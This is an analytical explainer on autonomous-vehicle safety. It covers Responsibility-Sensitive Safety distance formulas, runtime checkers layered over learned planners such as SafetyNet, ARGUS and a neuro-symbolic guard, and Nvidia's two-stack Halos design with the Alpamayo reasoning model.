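*d* = max(0, *vr*·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*vr* + *ρ*·*a*)²/(2·*bmin*) − *vf*²/(2·*bmax*)).

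The formula takes the maximum with zero because the rest of the expression is negative when the front car is much faster. In the example, *d* is 15.4 + 124 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

If we assume that the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance halves to about 42 metres, even though the road and both cars' speeds are unchanged.

### The guarantee

The proof that this distance prevents collisions works by induction over time. A car starts in a safe state, because the rules forbid a stationary car to move off when its state is dangerous. Before it can hit the car in front, the gap must drop below the minimum. The rear car then makes its proper response, and the formula leaves just enough room for that response to end without contact, with the car either stopped or at a safe distance. The same argument applies from that point on.

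When several other vehicles are nearby, the car calculates its response to each one separately and obeys the lowest of any resulting limits on its acceleration. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. Such a rule could conflict with the requirement to brake for the vehicle ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently confirmed the lengthways part of the model with KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems.

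The formula guarantees that a car will never hit another from behind, provided the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than *bmax*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules, a result they call "utopia". *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which uses RSS to determine responsibility in simulated crashes, calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules at all times. When someone breaks them, a car following RSS must brake or swerve if that would prevent a crash, but it may have no way to prevent one.

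The rules for responsibility don't cover some crashes. Suppose a car follows a van at a safe distance, and the van swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The car may hit that vehicle, because it had enough room to stop behind a braking van but not behind something already standing still. Under RSS, the car isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the van was keeping its own distance, and the van, which broke the rules, wasn't in the crash.

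The proof does not depend on how a car chooses its path, so engineers can also apply RSS to a learned planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes software that hands control to a simple fallback controller whenever the RSS condition fails. In the Fail2Drive test with the blocked road, the formula would have required TransFuser++ to brake, even though the situation was new to the planner.

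### Sensors, brakes and ice

If the sensors in the example measure the front car's speed as 32 m/s when it is actually 30 m/s, the calculated minimum gap is almost 8 metres too short. If they miss the front car, the formula can't give a gap at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. This makes missed detections less likely, but the guarantee about distances doesn't cover them.

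Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the model's physics in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the research and employed Weast, but the paper openly describes the model's weaknesses. One is that the formula compares where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. If the front car in the example brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the original formula allows a gap of zero, while the version Koopman and colleagues propose requires about 2.4 metres. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car.

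Friction matters far more. With both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), Koopman and colleagues calculate minimum gaps between 1.4 and 727 metres, depending on how hard each car can brake. The longest gap is for a rear car on ice behind a front car with excellent grip. This can happen on a single snowy road, where the front car may brake in a cleared tyre track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice. Slopes, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes also change the stopping distance, and the car can't measure most of these before it brakes.

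A car that always kept a 727-metre gap would be impractical in summer. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into many small sets of conditions, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, and calculating the worst case within each. This allows shorter gaps on good roads. The proof then holds within each set, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one. On a bridge in near-freezing weather, for instance, it should switch to the settings for ice before it detects any.

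### Caution and traffic flow

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness, and they want regulators to set the values. A very high *bmax* covers almost any car in front, including one with racing brakes. If it is infinite, the rear car must treat every moving vehicle as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 139 metres.

To estimate roughly how much traffic each choice allows, suppose every car is 5 metres long, drives at 30 m/s and keeps exactly the minimum gap, with the other parameters as before.

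| *bmin* | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 | 1,200 |
| 6 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 | 2,300 |
| 8 m/s² | 21 m | 0.7 | 4,100 |

These figures are upper limits, because real traffic is never so regular. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour, so the most cautious setting would cut its capacity by about 40%.

Traffic recordings don't establish which value is right. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied the formula to highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways. The researchers set *bmin* at 6 m/s² so that the result roughly matched a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Their values give about 48 metres at 100 km/h. The value of *bmin* therefore comes from a convention about good driving, and some pairs of cars in the recordings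 came closer than the resulting distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers travelling at 30 m/s often leave much less than 45 metres to the car ahead. They use this to argue that a car shouldn't have to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden by the one ahead. But their formula requires almost the same distance when *bmin* is 6 m/s². It permits the shorter gaps they describe only if the rear car can be relied on to brake nearly as hard as the front car.

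Another option is to estimate the parameters from how people drive. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts the movement of other vehicles, infers acceleration and braking limits from their past paths, partly to avoid excessive caution. However, ordinary traffic contains little emergency braking, so limits estimated this way could be too low for an emergency.

### Assumptions about other road users in IEEE 2846

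In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for choosing these assumptions. For a set of driving scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model such as RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the choice with a pedestrian beside the road. A driver could allow for the pedestrian to leap sideways into traffic at any moment, or only for what is reasonably foreseeable from experience. The standard takes the second approach.

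Choosing values for the assumptions is a separate task, covered by a companion guide, IEEE 3321. The guide offers ways to find these values, update them as a scene develops and, according to IEEE (2024), validate them by analysing the safety model's resulting behaviour. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* says that compliance with the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Two manufacturers could both consider how hard the car in front may brake, as the standard calls for, and still keep very different distances. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has its own model of a careful human driver.

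### Passing the double-parked lorry

A car that waits behind the double-parked lorry is safe under RSS, however long it stays there. The rules limit how the car may pass but never require it to. They also don't help it tell whether the lorry is making a delivery or queuing at a red light, because *vf* is zero in both cases.

If the planner decides to pass, the car will face oncoming traffic, for which RSS has a second formula. The minimum distance is the sum of the distances the two vehicles need to respond and stop, and the vehicle on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. In this example, the speeds are the ones used earlier, 20 km/h for the car and 50 km/h for the oncoming vehicle. The car brakes at 4 m/s² and the other vehicle at 3 m/s². With *ρ* and *a* as before, the minimum is about 56 metres. It rises to about 90 metres if the oncoming driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond.

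The gap also shrinks by 105 metres during the pass, as calculated earlier, so the car must pull out with at least 161 metres clear to have 56 metres left at the end. If it pulls out with only 100, the gap falls below the minimum partway through and both vehicles brake, as the rules require. They stop facing each other beside the lorry. The guarantee has held, since nobody has collided, but the street is blocked in both directions.

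The person who might step out from in front of the lorry is harder to deal with. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a child hidden behind a parked vehicle won't suddenly run into its path, because otherwise it would have to crawl past every parked car. If a child does run out, the car could hit the child without being responsible under RSS. Koopman and colleagues agree that assuming a child behind every car would bring traffic to a standstill, but they would vary the assumption with the circumstances, so that the car goes slower when children are nearby and very slowly if a ball rolls into the road.

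### Gestures and other signals

A ball in the road matters because a child may be running after it. The ball's distance from the car has little to do with that, just as distance has little to do with what most signals between people on the road mean.

RSS uses traffic lights to decide which route has priority, but it has no term for gestures. If a police officer holds up a hand to stop a car at a green light, RSS treats the officer as a pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car must be able to stay 50 centimetres away from a pedestrian standing in a residential street. A car could keep that distance and still drive past an officer who was ordering it to stop.

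Other software must first read the officer's gesture and change the priorities. If it misreads the gesture, RSS will calculate correct distances for the wrong situation. The rule that right of way is given, not taken, helps somewhat, because the car must still brake for crossing traffic that entered the junction at a safe distance. The basic rules don't cover even ordinary turn signals. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, proposes versions that account for them, because a blinking light changes what other drivers should do.

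The whole field shares this limitation. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers usually back their methods for physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on testing for situations that are unfamiliar or depend on meaning. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) likewise lists RSS separately from monitors that check relationships between the things in a scene.

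### Mobileye's defence and current use

Mobileye responds to the charge of excessive caution by saying that RSS plans for the reasonable worst case, not everything physically possible. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the three original RSS authors, claims that the method can eliminate road accidents without reducing traffic flow. The paper also adapts RSS to driver assistance, where the car would brake mildly when a human driver gets too close. Its mathematical guarantee again requires everyone to comply, and its claim about traffic flow depends on the parameters. Mobileye has also invited outsiders to name any scenario that a car using RSS could not handle.

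Mobileye still uses RSS as one part of a larger system. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, the company addresses four types of error separately and uses RSS for planning errors. Mobileye's slides place RSS among the fixed calculations that the company combines with learned components, in contrast to Tesla's end-to-end approach.

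Mobileye is developing another layer for situations where the car has to understand what a scene means. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes software that interprets the scene and runs more slowly than the planner. It can make the car drive more cautiously, give way or refrain from overtaking, but it doesn't steer or brake. Its interpretations aren't backed by a proof like the one for following distance.

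Mobileye also treats rare cases as unsolved. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that more data and larger models reduce rare, safety-critical errors too slowly, and they present a tool that searches for failures automatically. The company plans to operate about 100 of its own robotaxis in a large US city from 2027, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026).

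## A rule-based layer over a learned planner

A formula for safe distance affects a learned planner only when a runtime checker applies it to the planner's output. The checker can enforce other written rules in the same way, and can substitute a safer path or command when the output breaks a rule. Engineers can inspect these rules line by line, even if they can't explain how the planner chose its path.

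Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, put a rule-based layer over a learned planner and drove the combination through downtown San Francisco. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang et al., 2021) presents this as the first demonstration of its kind. Researchers have since changed what such a layer checks and how it responds, and Waymo's driverless cars now have a validation layer. Most of the remaining problems were already present in SafetyNet.

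### The Simplex architecture

The basic design, called Simplex, is much older than learned planners. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted industrial software that would stay dependable while engineers kept changing it.

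A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but has no guarantee, and a safety controller simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor switches control between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the learner drives until the instructor has to take over.

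In a simple example, a fast program that nobody fully trusts sorts a list. A short program checks the result, and if it is wrong, a slow but proven program sorts the list again. The check needs only the original list and the sorted one. Checking a driving path also requires knowing where everyone else on the road will be over the next few seconds, which software can only estimate.

This design appeals to engineers because they can concentrate their proofs on the small parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that would certify an otherwise unverifiable controller by verifying the monitor, the switch and the safety controller instead. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the safety controller, so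 it can itself be a neural network.

### One planning cycle in SafetyNet

SafetyNet has a learned planner but isn't an end-to-end system, because separate perception software first turns the sensor data into a list of objects. In each cycle the planner receives the positions, sizes and recent movements of nearby road users, along with a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the route. It outputs a path as a series of future states, each with a position, heading, speed, acceleration and curvature.

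The layer then tests the path in three ways. The physical feasibility check compares acceleration, curvature and their rates of change against limits that the team obtained by testing the real car. For comfort, the team usually set these limits tighter than the car needed. The legality check rejects a path that runs a stop sign or a red light, violates someone's right of way or leaves the drivable surface. The collision check compares each point on the path with the positions that a prediction module forecasts for other road users, and requires minimum distances and time gaps.

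If the planner's path fails any check, the layer rejects it and generates alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance to the vehicle in front and some make an emergency stop. The layer runs the same checks on each alternative and executes the acceptable one closest to the planner's original path.

None of the legality checks explicitly bans crossing the centre line, so the planner may propose a way round the double-parked lorry. If the layer rejects that path as too risky, the car waits, because all the layer's alternatives follow the lane and only the learned planner can propose a pass.

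### SafetyNet in simulation and in San Francisco

Vitelli and colleagues trained the planner on 300 hours of human driving from Palo Alto and San Francisco and tested it on another 80 hours. Their closed-loop simulator let other road users slow down for the car but otherwise kept them on their recorded paths. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Planner alone | Planner with the layer |
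|---|---|---|
| Collision (within 5 cm of an obstacle, road user or road edge) | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness (much slower than the human driver, and behind) | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer cut collisions by 95%, while passiveness rose by 29.5%. Uncomfortable braking became rarer, probably because the layer's limits rule out abrupt manoeuvres.

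The layer helped the planner more than extra training data did. With 5 hours of training data, the planner's predicted position four seconds ahead was on average 2.52 metres from the human driver's. That distance fell to 1.22 metres with 150 hours, but only to 1.18 with 300. With the layer switched on, collisions were rare even for planners trained on less than 50 hours. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that the layer makes it safe to deploy immature planners. That conclusion is too strong for driverless use, because 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is still one every 217 miles, even if some of them are only near-contacts.

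The rejected paths also showed what the planner had learned badly. It cut corners, treated buses as if they were about the size of cars, and sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles near traffic lights. The researchers traced this last fault to the artificial disturbances they had added to the training data, the standard remedy for compounding errors.

The layer also missed some failures. In one simulation, an acceptable path took the car close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The rules set no minimum distance from the line and did not fully allow for prediction errors, so the fallback path passed too close to the other vehicle.

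The car drove just over 150 miles on San Francisco streets with safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered round parked cars, and the rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues don't report how often the safety drivers intervened. The distance is too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a car would have about a 50% chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

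### A guard on the final command

The neuro-symbolic guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues works one step later than SafetyNet, on the command sent to the pedals and steering. They attached it to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end planner that uses cameras, lidar and radar, without retraining the planner.

The command consists of two numbers, one for steering and one that runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. Five rules limit these numbers, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and how far the wheels may turn at a given speed. The obstacle rule uses a version of the stopping distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. When a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all five. For example, if the planner outputs 0.6 for throttle, but the speed rule allows at most 0.2 and the red-light rule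 at most −0.4, the car brakes at −0.4 and keeps the planner's steering.

Most of the limits come from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in the distance available, √(2*ad*), where *a* is the braking rate and *d* the distance. With 20 metres to a stop line and braking of 4 m/s², this speed is about 46 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h has to slow down.

The guard checks for obstacles along the planned path instead of straight ahead, so it doesn't brake for every car parked at the kerb. If the path swerves round an obstacle, the guard narrows the strip it checks and allows the manoeuvre. In the tests, it also used radar to detect solid objects that the planner hadn't recognised, including a wall painted to look like open road.

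Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on the paired routes of Fail2Drive.

| Planner | Success, familiar routes | Driving Score, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Driving Score, changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3% | 90.2 | 70.7% | 79.5 |
| TransFuser v6 with guard | 92.3% | 86.7 | 81.3% | 80.0 |

On the changed routes, BridgeDrive, the best learned planner without a guard, succeeded in 75.0% of runs. The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians, from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, and with fixed objects, from 15.0% to 7.7%. Collisions with vehicles fell less, from 4.7% to 3.3%. Infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0% of routes, and more runs timed out. The success rate does not count slow driving, so it makes the guard look better than it would if slow driving were included.

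The figures for the planner alone come from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves with the same model. Differences between the two set-ups could account for part of the gain.

### Safety in training and path selection

In DriveSafer, Sural and Rajkumar try to make the planner propose better paths. Rajkumar had worked with Sha on the 1995 report, but this approach differs from the Simplex switch. DriveSafer starts with DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates several candidate paths, and adds training penalties for leaving the drivable area, getting too close to others and moving jerkily.

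As *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out, the safety constraints of VAD, an earlier end-to-end planner, apply only during training. DriveSafer adds a second stage that runs while the car is driving. It generates variants of the planner's preferred path, with 5% changes in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all of them against the map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest. A four-second path at motorway speed can cover 100 metres, so a slight change of heading may be enough to keep the path on the road.

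On NAVSIM, DriveSafer reduced DiffusionDrive's catastrophic failures (cases with a score of zero) from 653 to 340, a drop of 48%. Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Cases in which the path left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the collision-avoidance score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. This makes sense because the map shows where the road ends but not what a cyclist will do next. Relying on the map also means that the car must know its position to within a fraction of a lane.

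Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of training and selection, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The selection stage has no separate fallback, such as an emergency stop, so if all the candidates are dangerous, it picks the least dangerous one.

### Predicted hazards

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) attached a checker to three end-to-end planners (TCP, UniAD and VAD). The checker predicts how the car and everyone nearby will move over the next three seconds, and enlarges the predicted outline of each road user to allow for errors. It checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling, which means stopping for no valid reason. It monitors for these problems over several cycles before it takes over.

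If enough of the most recent checks find a hazard, a rule-based driver takes over. It can slow down or plan a route round an obstacle, and it returns control only after 20 clean checks in a row. In one test, UniAD stopped indefinitely behind a vehicle partly blocking its lane, while Argus steered the car round it through a neighbouring lane with traffic in the same direction.

Argus prevented 64% of violations overall. On the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive, it raised the three planners' success rates from 14–17% to 33–40%. Wang and colleagues also report an average improvement of 150% in Driving Scores, which is misleading because it averages a 54% gain on the short routes with a 247% gain on a set of long routes. On the long routes, scores rose from less than 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no planner completed a route without a violation.

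### Safe commands that ruin the journey

All these checkers test for problems in the next few seconds. A command can pass such a test and still make the journey impossible, for example by taking the car past its last chance to turn off. To catch such commands, Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that simulates each high-level command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe, miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or exceed its fuel budget.

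The researchers deliberately inserted faulty commands into a simple motorway simulator and ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Successful journeys | Journey faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, immediate safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Prediction, immediate safety only | 48% | 0% |
| Journey rules, current state only | 44% | 41% |
| Journey rules and safety, with prediction | 73% | 59% |

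The safety-only monitors detected no journey faults because they had no rules about journeys. The last two rows are more useful to compare. A monitor that had the rules but checked only the present found many faults, but too late to save the journey. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, a learned controller succeeded in 28% of journeys on its own and 75% with the full monitor.

For a driverless car, a restricted area could be the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). A checker that tests only distances would let the car leave its permitted area as long as it didn't hit anything.

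### Shared blind spots

A checker can't reject a path for hitting an object that is missing from its input. SafetyNet's layer relies on the same perception software as its planner. If that software misses a pedestrian, the planner may drive towards the person and the layer will approve the path.

Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 situations and a checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If the two kinds of error are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 situations. But if half of the planner's errors come from objects that the shared perception software missed, the checker misses all of those errors too, and a dangerous path gets through about once in 2,000 situations, which is 50 times as often.

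Argus's performance can depend heavily on perception. When Wang and colleagues gave it exact positions from the simulator, its success rate with UniAD rose from 40% to 52%, and violations of stop signals disappeared. On routes that required overtaking, TCP and VAD each succeeded 20% of the time, with or without Argus. When Argus had exact positions, their success rates rose to 33% and 44%, respectively.

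The guard's radar check is partly independent of the cameras, so it can catch some objects that they miss, but it can't read a gesture or see the colour of a traffic light. Nvidia goes further and runs a conventional driving stack beside its learned model. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, 2026) proposes monitoring the perception system itself, with one monitor for its function and another for anomalies, because its performance is uncertain in surroundings it wasn't trained on.

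### False alarms

A strict checker will sometimes reject a safe path. On average, Argus caught 94.2% of the violations in its tests, and 63.9% of its takeovers were necessary. When the researchers made it react to a single warning, it caught every violation on ten routes with UniAD, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary. When they made it wait for eight warnings out of ten, it missed half of the violations.

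As with novelty detectors, false takeovers make up a larger share of all takeovers when danger is rarer than in a benchmark full of hazards. Suppose a planner produces 10 dangerous paths per 1,000 km. A checker with Argus's average figures catches 9.4 of them and makes about 5.3 false takeovers. The table assumes that the planner then improves but the rate of false takeovers stays the same, because they arise in ordinary traffic.

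| Dangerous paths per 1,000 km | Caught | False takeovers | Share of takeovers that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 5.3 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 5.3 | 1.7% |

Suppose that one false takeover in 100 makes the car brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind. The checker then causes 0.053 crashes per 1,000 km. If every dangerous path would otherwise end in a crash, the checker prevents more crashes than it causes in all three rows, but it causes more than it prevents once the planner produces fewer than about one dangerous path per 18,000 km. The crashes it causes may be less serious, since being hit from behind is usually less harmful than hitting a pedestrian. But engineers still have to reduce false takeovers as the planner improves, or the checker may eventually do more harm than good.

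### Late rejections and dangerous stops

A car keeps moving while the system waits for several warnings. Argus took about 365 milliseconds per check when it worked from camera images, mainly to build its picture of the surroundings. At 50 km/h, a real car that had to wait for four checks in a row would travel about 20 metres before the system responded.

A checker may also not look far enough ahead. In the earlier example of the double-parked lorry, the pass takes 5.4 seconds and requires 105 metres of clear road. Suppose only 90 metres are clear. At a combined speed of 70 km/h, the car and the oncoming vehicle close about 58 metres in three seconds, so a checker with a three-second horizon detects no collision and lets the car pull out. It detects the danger about 1.6 seconds later, when the car is already 9 metres into the pass, although it should have rejected the path before the car pulled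 out.

Tsai and Hariri measured the effect of looking further ahead. With a horizon of one step, their monitor saved 52% of journeys and used its fallback almost 17 times per run. With four steps, it saved 72% and used the fallback about five times. But a longer horizon relies on predictions that become less certain the further they reach. In a separate test without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on the horizon.

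Detecting the problem may still not be enough. In all 30 journeys that failed under Tsai and Hariri's full monitor, the fallback had activated but couldn't prevent the failure. It could only follow the lane and slow down, and most of these failures happened in dense traffic.

One remedy is to switch earlier. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* adds a safety margin to each switching condition, so that a backup starts while it can still succeed. The design has two backups in sequence. The first still pursues the car's goal, and the second, with its own margin, only avoids collisions. Another remedy is to plan for several outcomes. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway that might cut in. A reactive planner responds once it detects the cut-in, whereas a proactive one chooses a path from which it can respond safely whether or not the other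 car moves over.

Most fallbacks end by stopping the car, which can be dangerous depending on where it stops. In one of the guard's failures, TransFuser v6 planned a route into the oncoming lane. The only permissible command left was to stop, so the guard stopped the car and the run timed out. That is better than a collision in the benchmark, but on a real road a car stopped in the oncoming lane would be a serious hazard. The guard can't steer back to safety, because it can only restrict the planner's commands and has no path of its own.

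Argus counts stalling as a hazard for this reason, and lets its rule-based driver find another way round. That driver must then judge whether the way is clear, as the planner did, using the same cameras. Letting the vehicle keep moving therefore brings back some of the risk that stopping was supposed to remove.

### How far the results carry over to the road

The rules work the same way in a simulator and in a car, so a checker that calculates stopping distance from a given speed and braking rate will get the same answer in both. The inputs are less likely to match. A checker that relies on detected objects can fail on the road because of perception errors that did not show up in the simulator, as the modular planner did in the model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

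The tests also leave out different parts of driving. NAVSIM scores single paths of a few seconds and isn't a closed-loop test, so it can't show whether DriveSafer would avoid a crash over a whole drive. Tsai and Hariri used a simulator without realistic sensors and chose the faults themselves. Wang and colleagues' rule-based driver uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road, and aims for a gap of only a quarter of a second to the vehicle in front. Engineers would have to change both settings for a real car, which could change the results considerably.

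Comparisons with and without a checker in the same simulator still provide fair evidence that explicit rules remove many of a learned planner's crude errors, such as leaving the road or driving into a stationary object, but make the car slower. They don't give a crash rate for public roads. None of the four later papers reports a road test, so the only road evidence for any of these designs is SafetyNet's 150 miles. Trained safety drivers supervised all 150.

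## Nvidia: a conventional stack beside a model that states its reasoning

A rule-based layer like SafetyNet's can reject a planner's path round a double-parked lorry, but it can't propose a better one. Nvidia, which sells carmakers driving software and the chips that run it, puts a complete conventional driving system beside the learned one, so the car has a second full plan if it rejects the first. Nvidia has also released Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a short reason before it outputs each path. Engineers can check this stated reason as well as the speeds and distances, which don't show the purpose of a manoeuvre.

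### Choosing between two plans

Nvidia calls its vehicle safety system Halos. A diagram in its product brief (Nvidia, 2025) shows an end-to-end model and a modular stack with the usual stages of perception, prediction and planning. It also includes safety guardrails and a component for anomalies and uncertainty. The car's controls receive either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". In a post about the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia says the end-to-end stack does the core driving while the conventional stack runs in parallel for safety. Constellation Research reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts.

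None of these descriptions gives the rule for choosing between the plans, although that rule determines what the second stack adds. Suppose the end-to-end model proposes to pass the double-parked lorry and the modular stack proposes to wait. If the selector always picks the more cautious plan, the car waits, just as it would without a learned planner. If it accepts any end-to-end plan that keeps certain minimum distances, whether the car passes depends only on those guardrails, and the modular plan is used only when the end-to-end plan fails them. A better selector would have to assess independently whether this pass is safe, which is the question the two planners disagree on.

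A second stack can also help when the first misses an object, if its perception is separate. In a post on the CLA's crash-test award, Nvidia claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. But the conventional stack also uses learned components. The modular software described in Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* runs more than 20 neural networks alongside older computer-vision methods, and its planner then scores possible paths. Engineers can read the scoring rules, but the scores still depend on networks that may have trouble with the same unusual object as the end-to-end model.

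### What runs in the Mercedes

DRIVE AV, the two-stack software, is the part Nvidia supplies for production cars, starting with the CLA. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it throughout. The conventional stack backs up the learned planner, and the driver backs up both. The reporter who took the wheel when a Mercedes crossed the centre line in San Francisco was acting as that backup. Mercedes developed the car's system with Nvidia.

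Alpamayo's role in production cars is less clear. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Huang announced the CLA as the first passenger car "featuring Alpamayo", according to Nvidia's account. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports the company's explanation that Alpamayo is a "teacher" model in the cloud and that smaller versions will eventually run in cars. Both can be true if Nvidia used Alpamayo to train the CLA's model. Nvidia's post about the CLA's software doesn't mention written reasoning, so there is no good evidence that the production car generates any, let alone checks it.

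Several of the safety claims come only from Nvidia, including the claim that Halos keeps the vehicle within defined safety parameters and, in the Nvidia announcement of Alpamayo, that such models can "think through novel or rare scenarios step by step". According to the safety report, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Nvidia's operating system and development processes and assessed some of its hardware, and TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. These independent assessments can show that a computer handles faults properly, but they don't establish that the selector picks the right plan on a street the model has never seen. The CLA's five-star Euro NCAP rating is also independent, but it covers crash protection and crash avoidance, not how well the car drives across a city.

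### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

Nvidia's model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs actions. Its inputs are two seconds of video, the car's own recent motion and, optionally, a route instruction. In the published experiments, the video came from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. The model first writes its reason, for instance that it is nudging right to avoid construction barriers. It then outputs a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. The path generator receives the text as an input, so the text can influence the path.

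Writing out its reasoning slows the model down. On a powerful workstation graphics card, each cycle took 99 milliseconds, of which 70 went on generating about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. A version that output only a path took 29 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds.

Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to output paths, using data from Nvidia's collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. In the second, it learns to imitate the reasons and paths in 700,000 labelled video segments. People labelled roughly a tenth of these, and large AI models labelled the rest. Each label combines a driving decision from a fixed list with the causes of that decision. Labellers had to find the causes in the two seconds before the decision, so that they wouldn't attribute it to something the car couldn't yet have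 seen.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with three rewards. Another AI model grades the written reason from 0 to 5. A rule-based program converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gives 1 point if they match the written reason and 0 if they don't. The third reward favours smooth paths that avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's.

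### Closed-loop results in rare situations

Nvidia tested the model in AlpaSim, its own simulator, which reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. The company chose 75 difficult 20-second situations and compared the model with a version trained on the same segments without the reasons.

| Measure | Path only | Reason and path |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
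| Runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same distance, ignoring close encounters from behind | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The model with reasoning left the road less often, which is the clearest gain. *Alpamayo-R1* also claims a 25% reduction in close encounters, but a fall from 4% to 3% in 75 runs is a difference of about one run, well within the margin of error. The last row hardly changes. Other road users in the simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. Nvidia also excluded events in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded drive, because the simulated images become unreliable beyond that distance. A car that handles a novel situation badly may well stray that far.

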